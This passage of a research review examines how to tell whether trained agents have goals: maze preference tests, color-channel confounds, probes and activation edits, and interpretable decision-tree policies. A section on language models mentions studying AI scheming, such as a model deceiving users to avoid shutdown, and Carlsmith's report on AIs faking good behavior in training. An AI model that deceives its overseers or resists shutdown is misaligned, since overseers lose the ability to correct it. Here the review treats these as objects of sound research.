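$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The scores of A and B then differ by 1, as do the scores of B and C. The scores of A and C therefore differ by 2, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Such scores cannot fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

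For each agent, Brown and Young calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Their success rate of nearly 90% is an average over all 298 agents, including some that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The average excludes near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Such consistency may not show that the agents had goals. A simple device could measure how red and how cross-shaped each object is, add the two numbers and steer toward the object with the larger total. Its choices would be consistent because each object has one total, but this looks more like attraction to features than pursuit of a goal.

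Brown and Young's model comparison suggests that something similar explains much of the order in their data. They scored each model by the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better, and counted "reaches neither object" as a possible outcome.

| How the predictions were made | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Each agent has a value for each color and each shape, and adds them | 0.125 |
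| Each agent has a separate value for each object | 0.092 |

Adding up features achieves about 88% of the improvement gained by giving every object its own value, with fewer than half as many parameters. Both methods were evaluated on the data they were fitted to. So an observer can describe most of these preferences without supposing that the agents care about whole objects.

On the other hand, the agents had to find their way around walls in mazes they had not seen to reach the color that attracted them, and some people may mean no more by a goal than an attraction combined with flexible navigation. An experimenter can learn from coherent choices which features attract an agent, but not what the agent would do if reaching those features stopped being worthwhile.

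Brown and Young found that an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, although only the red cross earned reward in the second stage. This shows that old preferences persist, but it does not count as failing a devaluation test, because no blue diamonds appeared in the second stage and the agent could not learn that they had become worthless.

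### Color, shape and what the network can see

Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape, while Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed color. After training on a yellow line, it usually took a yellow gem over a red line. The agents in the two studies may have learned different kinds of goals.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They found that in the original test, shrinking the picture to the agent's input size made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so an agent might have gone to the gem because it could not see the line. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, used smaller mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random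 seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference.

Then they replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now chose the line. The agents had the same training as before, so a general preference for color over shape could not explain this. The explanation Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose is that a network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

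| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it takes the yellow gem and seems to prefer color. Given a choice between the gem and a green line, it can detect both, and it may take the line because of its shape. Nothing in the training determines which channel a network relies on. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, roughly equal numbers preferred each. Agents that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and still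 preferred the red line to the yellow gem.

So the original maze agent's choice of the gem may partly reflect what it could detect rather than a preference between two objects it could see. The same ambiguity arises with the CoinRun agent, which might not recognize a moved coin. An experimenter can check by offering each object alone, since an agent that ignores a red line in an otherwise empty maze probably does not see it as something to reach.

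It remains unclear why Brown and Young's result differs. They connect the influence of shape to a known bias in convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network. The studies differ in their mazes, image sizes, networks and colors. Brown and Young's training objects were black, red or blue, never a mixture such as yellow. Not all of their agents matched the average. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red.

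They trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek show that the seed alone can change a preference. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A test can therefore establish what one trained agent prefers, but many agents are needed to show that a kind of training produces a certain goal.

### Controls for claims about language models

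In the maze experiments, changing a color was enough to undermine a plausible explanation of what the agents wanted. Researchers who study whether language models secretly pursue their own aims, often called scheming, face a harder version of this problem because the models write fluently about aims. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They say that the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

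One way to test for a goal is to change whether the behavior serves it. If a model appears to deceive its user to avoid being shut down, an experimenter could use a text version of contingency degradation, keeping the story as similar as possible but making the deception irrelevant to the shutdown. If the model deceives just as often, avoiding shutdown was probably not the reason.

Even if a language model stops doing something once it becomes pointless, that does not establish that it has a goal. It has read many stories in which characters do the same, so it may stop because that is how such a text usually continues. Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking whether other language models, given only the text and a description of what will be measured, can predict the result. If they can, the experiment does not distinguish an internal state from a continuation of the text. Schulz and Scheuber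 reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states, 11 of them from AI safety. Most compared the machine with an unaltered copy, but none of the studies on machines trained on text used a test to rule out text continuation as the explanation.

### What designed environments can and cannot identify

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study how many environments this takes and distinguish two reasons why the result can be ambiguous. Some reward functions make the same behavior optimal in every environment, for example because one is twice the other, so no experiment needs to distinguish them. Others make the same behavior optimal in the environments tested but would lead to different behavior elsewhere. CoinRun's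 training levels leave this second kind of ambiguity, which better experiments can remove.

If the observer can choose the environments freely, the number needed is only

$$O\big(\log(d/\epsilon)\big)$$

where d measures the size of the problem and ε the error allowed. Halving the allowed error therefore adds only a roughly constant number of environments. For observers with less freedom, Amin and Singh give a method that picks each new environment to exclude as many remaining reward functions as possible. In a simple maze it did much better than inferring the reward from a single environment.

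The guarantee assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in each environment. An agent following a heuristic violates this assumption, and the experimenter can sometimes detect the violation. In the three-room example, the agent that always presses right ends up in the right-hand room. If the experimenter swaps the controls so that pressing right moves it left, it ends up in the left-hand room instead. The only reward on rooms that makes this behavior optimal in both environments values all rooms equally. No informative goal fits the behavior, which is evidence for a heuristic. But if the agent cannot detect the swap, it might still want to be in the right-hand room and falsely believe that pressing right will take it there.

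False or unknown beliefs make an agent's decisions harder to predict, even for an observer who knows its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make assumptions that favor the observer. The agent acts optimally according to an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances in which it makes them and the resulting utility. They then ask which decisions the observer can rule out in a changed environment.

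In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. They describe two internal models that agree on everything that happens in training. Now suppose that a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at the better level. Working through their equations gives these chances of a good outcome:

| The system's internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | What it would choose |
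|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

The observer knows what the system wants and has seen all the training data, but cannot say which treatment it will choose.

Their theorem states when an observer can do better. If outcomes are simply good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = 0) and there is no other context, it reduces to a short condition. When an intervention sets some variable to the value z, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if there is another decision d with

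$$P_d(z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,\,Y=0)>1$$

These are probabilities in the training environment. In the medical example, the sum is 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1, so neither can be excluded. The sum can exceed 1 only if z was already common in training.

Bellot and colleagues do not discuss CoinRun, but the condition suggests why its training levels reveal so little. Both terms would be zero because coins never appeared away from the end wall, although the theorem assumes that every situation has at least some small probability. Even if an observer knew that the agent wanted coins, its training behavior would not show whether it would fetch one from a ledge, because it might believe that coins on ledges are worth nothing. Testing it with a coin on a ledge shows what it does there, but if it runs past, either its desires or its beliefs could be the reason. Bellot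 and colleagues argue that to make agents predictable, researchers will need to design the agents' world models or work out what those models contain.

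## What it means for a goal to be represented inside a network

An agent that runs past a coin on a ledge may not have the coin as a goal, or it may estimate that coins on ledges are worthless. Researchers often cannot tell which from behavior alone, so some look inside the network. A neural network uses layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, to turn its input into a move, and a researcher can record or change any of them. But none of the activations is marked as a goal, and people have meant quite different things by saying that a network represents one.

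### Four claims about a network's goal

Consider an invented agent that has to reach a flag in a maze, with the flag in a new place each time. Someone who says that its network represents the flag as a goal could be claiming any of the following, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- One can decode the flag's position from the activations.
- The network uses that information to choose its moves.
- Overwriting the information sends the agent to a different place.
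- The network predicts where moves would lead and evaluates those outcomes by whether they reach the flag.

To test for decoding, a researcher trains a probe, a small model that guesses the flag's position g from the activations h. The simplest kind is linear, with a matrix W and a vector b that the researcher fits to examples:

$$\hat g = Wh+b$$

If the probe's guesses are good in new mazes, the activations carry the information. This is weak evidence of a goal, because the flag is visible on the screen and a network that merely copied the picture would carry the information too. If I measures how much one quantity tells us about another, and o is everything the network has observed, then

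$$I(g;h)\le I(g;o)$$

So the network can only keep some of the information about the flag, not add to it, though it may put that information in a form that is easier to read. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of the result is due to training. Decoding can still help rule out a lost capability. If a probe could locate coins on ledges from a CoinRun agent's activations, it would be harder to argue that the network cannot detect them there.

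To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on the activations by removing the part the probe reads, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the agent's moves change. Removing an unrelated part of the same size is a useful control, since any damage might make the moves worse. But passing this test doesn't show that the information represents the agent's goal, because information about walls would pass too.

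Redirection is a more specific test. The researcher overwrites the flag's stored position with that of an empty square, without changing the picture on the screen. If the stored position sets the target, the agent should go to the empty square about as skillfully as it went to the flag. Still, a fairly simple mechanism could produce this result. The network might just follow the rule "reduce the distance to the stored position," much as a thermostat adjusts to a new setting without working out what would happen if it left the heating off.

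To show that the network evaluates outcomes, the researcher has to find its predictions as well as its target. Suppose some activations encode that the left-hand path is a dead end. Changing this prediction to "the left-hand path leads to the flag", while leaving the flag's stored position alone, should make the agent go left. The researcher would also hope to find traces of paths that the network evaluated but the agent did not take. Even then, things other than the flag might also influence the agent's behavior, and the network might not plan in other situations. If the researcher finds no predictions, the network may still encode them in a form that nobody looked for.

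*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal.

The order of the four claims has an exception that matters for CoinRun, because a network could evaluate outcomes by a goal that a probe could not decode. The flag moves, which gives a probe differences to learn from, but the right-hand end of a level never moves. A probe trained to report "the goal is the right-hand end" could therefore be right by giving that answer every time, whatever the activations were. A network could plan toward the right-hand end without any activation that stands for this goal, if the weights it uses to score outcomes always favor the right. To find such a goal, a researcher would have to compare agents with different goals or find the scoring computation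 itself.

### Definitions that require structure

Hubinger and colleagues give one of the strictest definitions. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it has no goal and isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The objective that a learned optimizer uses in its search is its mesa-objective, which can differ from its behavioral objective. A bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but no mesa-objective.

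On this definition, only evidence that a network evaluates outcomes would establish that it has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN as an example, a network that searches through a tree of predicted states, although its designers built the search in rather than having it emerge from training. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes an agent that searches through its possible actions for ones that begin with the letter A. This is a counterexample to sufficiency, because the agent has a search and an explicit criterion but hardly a goal in the ordinary sense.

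Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a broader definition. They say that a policy plans toward internally represented goals when its choices regularly depend on predictions of which behaviors would bring about certain preferred outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns three models: one estimates the current state s, one predicts the next state from an action a, and one predicts the reward r in a state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions over the next H steps and gives each a score:

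$$\text{score}(a_{t:t+H})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H} r_k\Big],\qquad s_k\sim p(s_k\mid s_{k-1},a_{k-1}),\quad r_k\sim p(r_k\mid s_k)$$

PlaNet refines its plan using scores from a learned reward model. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. A network without separate models can also have goals if its weights and activations play the same roles. Ngo and colleagues consider the extent to which existing networks of this kind do so an open question. They also allow a network to have several goals at once, some intended and some not.

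PlaNet uses separate models to predict the next state and the reward, so a wrong goal and a lost capability need different remedies. Better predictions of the next state would probably make PlaNet more capable. But if its reward model were biased, they would help it plan toward the wrong outcome, which could make goal misgeneralization worse.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an Alignment Forum proposal that Hubinger advised on, applies the predictive criterion to an agent's internal mechanisms. An agent is mechanistically goal-directed if describing it in terms of goals helps to explain and predict those mechanisms. Roughly, the agent should be separable into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. The goal should occupy a fairly compact part of the mechanism, and the process should work in a broad range of environments.

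The proposal uses finite automata, simple machines that read symbols and move between states, to explain the difference between behavior and mechanism. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any path succeeds. A deterministic machine has only one next state for each symbol it reads. To accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic machine needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. The 1,024-state machine is therefore easiest to describe as if it were nondeterministic, though its mechanism is deterministic. Similarly, "it is trying to reach the flag" might be the shortest description of a network's behavior even if the network has no separate goal inside it.

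The proposal's conjecture is that an agent that behaves as if it had a goal will also have the corresponding mechanism, under some assumptions such as sufficiently complicated goals and diverse environments. If so, varied behavioral tests would be good evidence about structure. The conjecture is unproven, and the proposal leaves open whether a large collection of heuristics could do the same job. The assumptions also look doubtful for an agent trained only on CoinRun levels.

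In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets the more general aim of building a "thought logging" system. It would take in facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its environment, and output a running list of the system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. The list could include degrees of belief and desire, as in David Lewis's work, so a CoinRun log might read "coin on the ledge: belief 0.9, desire 0.1". An extension would also name the mechanism responsible for each attitude. With such a log, we could tell whether the agent fails to detect the coin or just doesn't pursue it. Chalmers calls the program highly nontrivial and notes that even for humans we have only piecemeal versions, based largely on behavior and occasionally on known correlations with brain states.

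### The lookup-table argument

Why require any structure at all, if an agent's behavior already fits a goal? The usual argument goes like this:

1. For any set of tests, there could be a table that lists every situation in the tests and, next to it, the move that a goal-pursuing agent would make.
2. A system that just looks up its moves in this table passes every test.
3. Such a system has no goal.
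4. Therefore passing the tests is not enough for having a goal.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with two tic-tac-toe players. One reads the rules and the board, works through the possible continuations, and picks the best move. The other looks up each position in a table. They play identically. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player still plays perfectly, while the player using the table keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone.

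The example supports the argument, but the two players do behave differently once someone changes the rules. A defender of behavioral criteria can therefore reply that the original tests were too narrow and that more tests are needed.

To block this reply, the table would have to match the searching player in every possible situation, under every possible set of rules. A few thousand entries are enough for tic-tac-toe under one set of rules. For an agent that sees a screen of 64 × 64 colored pixels, a table of every possible picture would need about $10^{29{,}592}$ entries. A trained network has far fewer weights than that, so it must exploit some regularity to produce its moves, and the practical question is whether that regularity involves a goal.

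A complete table also makes it less obvious that the system has no goal. A commenter on the tic-tac-toe example suggested that something goal-directed must have gone into creating or specifying the table, since somebody had to choose these moves out of all the possible ones. Someone replied that this was true, but that the goal need not be inside the system. Similarly, if training selected a heuristic because it earned reward, the reward explains why the network has the heuristic, but the network may not contain anything that refers to the reward or to the outcome it was for.

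So the argument works well against finite sets of tests, which are the only kind anyone can run, but it is less convincing against defining goals by complete behavior.

### Is having a goal a matter of behavior?

In 2020, the researcher Adam Shimi defended a purely behavioral definition of goal-directedness. He argued that we ask whether an AI system is goal-directed in order to predict whether it will be safe and whether it can compete with other systems, and that both depend only on what the system does. If two systems did the same thing in every possible environment, they would be equally safe, so calling only one of them goal-directed would not help predict safety. In his view, source code and activations would help researchers find out whether a system is goal-directed, but they would not be part of what "goal-directed" means.

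One commenter objected by comparing goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will throw a punch, but two equally angry people may act differently, and a person can fake anger or hide it. Anger is an internal state, and a purely behavioral definition would leave out much of what we mean by it. Shimi conceded that this probably defeated his argument from prediction, though he still wanted to treat two systems with the same complete behavior alike.

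Another commenter objected that although safety depends only on behavior, the things that help predict safety don't have to, because having a goal could be a cause of the behavior. The commenter added that goals are just one possible cause of danger, since nuclear weapons are dangerous without having goals.

Another objection was that the thought experiment should not shape our everyday concepts, because we will meet nothing like two generally capable systems that behave identically in every situation but work in very different ways. AlphaGo shows why mechanism matters in ordinary cases. It would be hard to tell from the moves alone whether the full program, which searches through possible games, or one of its networks without search was playing. Yet knowing which is playing would help us predict its moves in new positions.

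In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier ideas confused and made a more modest case. He wanted a clearer account of which behaviors goal-directed systems produce, and pointed out that even a structural definition has to imply something about behavior. A commenter asked about deception, since a system with a goal could temporarily imitate almost any behavior. Shimi answered that such a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. That is true of complete behavior, but an experimenter has to decide whether a system has a goal after seeing only part of its behavior.

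The two sides differ less in their experiments than in their definitions. Both would look inside the network and use what they found to predict behavior in untested situations. They would disagree about an agent whose mechanism was fully known and contained no goal, but whose behavior could still be predicted well by assuming it had one. A supporter of a behavioral definition could say that the agent had the goal anyway.

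### Clean and messy goals

Most structural definitions suggest that a network's goal is separate from the skills it uses to pursue that goal. *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a goal-pursuing engine, which contains the system's model of the world and its reasoning skills. Changing what is in the slot would point the same engine at a different target. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In messy goal-directedness, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it is hard to separate the goal from the skills.

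Carlsmith's main example is people. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which suggests that they have a general mechanism for reasoning about means and ends. But someone may also not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then grab one without deciding to. Carlsmith thinks that varied environments favor explicit reasoning, while the need to be fast in a narrow range of environments favors local rules. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb may do better than one who reasons through every trade, although those rules would fail in another market. Carlsmith expects that even somewhat superhuman AI systems may remain partly messy, and admits that the distinction is not fully clear to him.

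If trained agents are messy, requiring one explicit objective is too demanding, because much human behavior would not count as having a goal. Redirection tests would also give mixed results, since overwriting one activation might redirect the agent in some situations but do nothing in others, where a different heuristic controls its behavior. The overwrite might damage the agent's skills as well. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, one who loves the tasks and one who secretly cares about animals and needs the money. The second would probably do the job worse because horror and pity would interfere with his work. Removing his compassion would change both his values and his performance.

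A researcher could therefore report how often an edit redirects the agent, and in how many kinds of situations, instead of saying whether the network has a goal. This would fit Carlsmith's view that the difference is one of degree, but it gives up the sharp line between a goal and a heuristic that the structural definitions were supposed to provide. A large enough set of heuristics, each promoting the same outcome in its own situation, would fall somewhere in between.

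### A policy that anyone can read

In most of these disputes, nobody knows what the network is doing, but in one reported case of goal misgeneralization, one can read every rule the agent follows. SYMPOL, the method used in that case, trains a decision tree as the policy instead of a neural network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced the method and the case, and Marton (2026) describes both in detail in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*.

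In DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal square on a small grid without stepping into lava. In training, the goal square is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. Each node in the agent's decision tree tests whether a certain object is at a certain position in the 3 × 3 area that the agent can see. The trained agent solved the task consistently. But according to Marton, the tree had essentially learned only to keep an empty space on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. It had not learned how to get around lava, and the agent got stuck when the experimenters moved the goal square and the lava. Marton reports that ordinary neural-network policies failed in the same way.

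The experimenters then trained a new tree with the goal square and the lava in random places. It learned to avoid lava and walls, identify the goal square and walk into it, and it solved the randomized grids.

Marton does not apply the four claims about internal goals to these trees. The entries below are deductions from his description of their rules.

| Claim | Tree trained with a fixed goal square | Tree trained with random goal squares |
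|---|---|---|
| One can decode the goal square's position | Hardly: "not empty" could mean a goal, a wall or lava | Yes, when the square is in view |
| The tree uses the information to choose moves | No, it uses free space and lava | Yes |
| An edit redirects the agent | No, there is no target to overwrite | Probably: replace "goal square" with another object in every question |
| The tree predicts and evaluates outcomes | No | No |

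The first tree fits the definition of a heuristic because it contains no description of an outcome that the agent could bring about by other means. Changing "left" to "right" in its questions and swapping the turns to match should make the agent follow the opposite wall, but this doesn't show that the tree has a goal of following the wall, since editing any rule changes what the rule does. Under any of the structural definitions that require planning or search, this is not a misgeneralized goal. Marton calls it goal misgeneralization because the agent earned high reward without having captured the task.

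The second tree shows how redirection tests could mislead. If the edit worked, the agent would walk to whatever object the researcher named, but the tree would only be following rules such as "if the goal square is in front, go forward." It would pass three of the four tests without predicting anything. Another SYMPOL tree drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly. Its main rule is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving, so the car swings back and forth, gains speed and reaches the top. That main rule does not refer to the hilltop, so an agent can also reliably achieve the intended outcome without representing it.

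These readings are trustworthy because the tree is the policy. It is more common to train a neural network first and then fit a tree to imitate it. Marton measured the gap in reward, in standard deviations, between the trained policy and the tree that people would read. The gap was 3.4 and 2.5 for two versions of the imitation approach, where anything over 0.8 usually counts as large, and about 0.02 for SYMPOL. An explanation of an imitation tree may therefore describe a different agent from the one that was trained. SYMPOL's critic, which helps to train the tree, is still an ordinary neural network and is harder to read.

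People can disagree about whether the first tree shows goal misgeneralization even though we know its rules. That part of the disagreement is about the definition, so better tools for interpreting networks would not resolve it.

### Does probing assume that goals are inside?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the search for internal goals rests on a mistake. They argue that probing a model for goals makes sense only on the assumption that goals leave detectable traces in its internal states. They call this assumption essentialist and give two reasons to doubt it.

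Different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, which philosophers call multiple realizability, and even one system may contain several algorithms for it. A probe trained to detect cheese-seeking in one network may therefore fail to detect it in another. Goals may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse could learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. It would be looking for cheese even though nothing inside it represented cheese specifically, at least in a place where all yellow things are cheese.

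El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice represented how far they had progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard cite this finding and take it to mean that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

To test the assumption that networks directly encode goals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, though they grant that the probes' inductive biases could explain the result.

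The experiment does not show that the information was missing from the weights. A network's weights determine everything it does, so any difference in behavior between the networks trained on the two tasks had to be somewhere in their weights, and running each network on examples of both tasks could have revealed it. If there was no such difference, there was nothing for the probe to detect.

A tiny invented network shows how a probe can miss information that is there. It multiplies its input by a weight $w_1$ and the result by a weight $w_2$. One task needs a product of 6, the other a product of −6:

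| Task | Some weights $(w_1,w_2)$ that solve it |
|---|---|
| Product of 6 | (2, 3) and (−2, −3) |
| Product of −6 | (2, −3) and (−2, 3) |

Each weight averages zero for both tasks, so a linear probe on the raw weights cannot separate the tasks, but the product of the two weights can. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had more than one layer, their linear probes had this limitation. The nonlinear probes could in principle have learned to multiply weights, but with many weights, 1,000 examples may not have been enough.

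Most probes for a goal read the activations of one network while it runs, not the weights of many networks. Multiple realizability is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, such as the classifiers that Xu and Rivera trained to recognize goal-directedness in general. It matters much less to a researcher who trains a new probe for each network, because each probe only has to learn how one network represents the goal.

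A researcher can also treat the presence of a goal as a hypothesis that interventions can refute, rather than presupposing it. If overwriting the supposed goal does not redirect the agent, the researcher was wrong about that representation. The network might instead track its progress through a task, as the mice apparently did, and researchers can test for that with the same methods. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how goal-directed behavior emerges in realistic simulations. But simulations are also a finite set of tests, so they do not establish what an agent would do outside them.

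The yellow mouse objection is harder to answer because it is partly right. Whether "yellow thing" amounts to "cheese" does depend on the environment, which is presumably why Chalmers allows facts about the environment as an input to his thought log. For goal misgeneralization, however, an experimenter needs to know the internal part. A mouse that tracks yellow things will do well in training but go wrong when there is a yellow sponge in the maze. A probe could reveal this in advance, but only if the examples used to train and test it included yellow things that were not cheese. If all the examples came from the training mazes, "cheese" and "yellow thing" would label the same examples, so the probe, like the reward, could not distinguish them.

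## What has been found inside trained agents

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues say they were the first to locate a goal representation inside a trained policy network. They studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, but not the one that produced the famous result.

### The maze agent that usually went to the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze agents, one for each n from 1 to 15, with the cheese placed at random in the top-right n × n squares of the training mazes. The agent that ignores the cheese and goes to the top-right corner was trained with n = 1, so its cheese was always in that corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the agent trained with n = 5. Its cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, so going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward.

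These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to each square. The paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually start out together, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent on 10,000 new mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with the cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. In some of the others, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

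They then tried to predict which mazes would end with the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The distances were

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line,
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps, and
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

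The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger and the other two stayed the same. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising, because an agent that wanted to get the cheese quickly should care how many steps away the cheese is, but not whether it is just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, and that the agent has several goals that depend on the situation.

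The distances alone do not establish this. The agent might always have the goal of reaching the cheese but be unable to detect it from far away, which would be a partial loss of capability. Or it might follow a single rule that adds a pull toward the cheese to a pull toward the corner, with a stronger pull toward whichever is nearer.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each grid corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found eleven with high values at the location of the cheese, wherever it was.

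To test whether the agent used these channels, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the eleven channels' activations into its run on the first. If the channels only carry the cheese's location, copying them should change the agent's move only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, copying changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

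The appendix includes a control with eleven other randomly chosen channels. Each entry is the average change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a different place. But most of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so these channels seem to carry other information too. Mini and colleagues admit that these results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. The numbers are small partly because at most squares in a maze, the agent has no real choice between the cheese and the corner.

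Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. They set one number in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the direct path of t steps from the start to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step:

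$$P_{\rm path}(s_t\mid\pi)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These averages are not success rates, because an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.7 has about a 3% chance of following a ten-step path without a mistake, although it may still reach the target by a less direct route. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

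The edits worked best for squares near the path to the top-right corner. The agent often ignored a strong artificial signal at a distant square, just as it often ignored distant cheese. This counts against the idea that it fails to detect distant cheese, because the edit supplies the signal that detection would have produced. Something later in the network seems to reduce the signal's influence. This evidence is not conclusive, because an artificial signal in one channel affects the agent less than real cheese does.

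### Did the edits change what the agent wanted?

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations with and without cheese in the same maze and took the difference, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting it from the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, the agent behaved exactly as if the cheese were not there. The same vector worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the original maze. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more.

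The results fit better with the vector representing a belief that there is cheese in a certain place than a desire for cheese. If it represented a desire, it would probably work wherever the cheese was, and adding it might strengthen the desire. The appendix similarly concludes that subtracting the vector probably removes the agent's ability to see cheese at that location. The +5.5 edit, likewise, probably gave the agent a false belief about where the cheese was.

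That is still evidence about its goals, because the agent went where the cheese seemed to be. But the experiments do not show what makes the cheese or the corner attractive to the network. Mini and colleagues constructed a vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version whose open squares extended further into the top right. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. They identified no channels for the corner comparable to the eleven for the cheese.

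The agent with n = 5 is best described as attracted to both the cheese and the corner, to a degree that depends on the maze's layout. It usually went to the cheese when it had to choose, and part of its network tracked the cheese and influenced its moves, but it passed up the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes. Neither "it learned to go to the corner" nor "it learned to go to the cheese" is therefore a complete description. This pattern resembles what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness.

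None of this overturns the original result. Mini and colleagues report that the agents with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. The channel experiments do not show whether those agents track distant cheese internally but ignore it, or never learned to track it. The agent with n = 1 never needed to locate the cheese in training, so it may lack channels that track it. Running the same probes on that agent would help decide whether the best-known maze example shows a wrong goal or a lost capability.

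### Plans inside a Sokoban player

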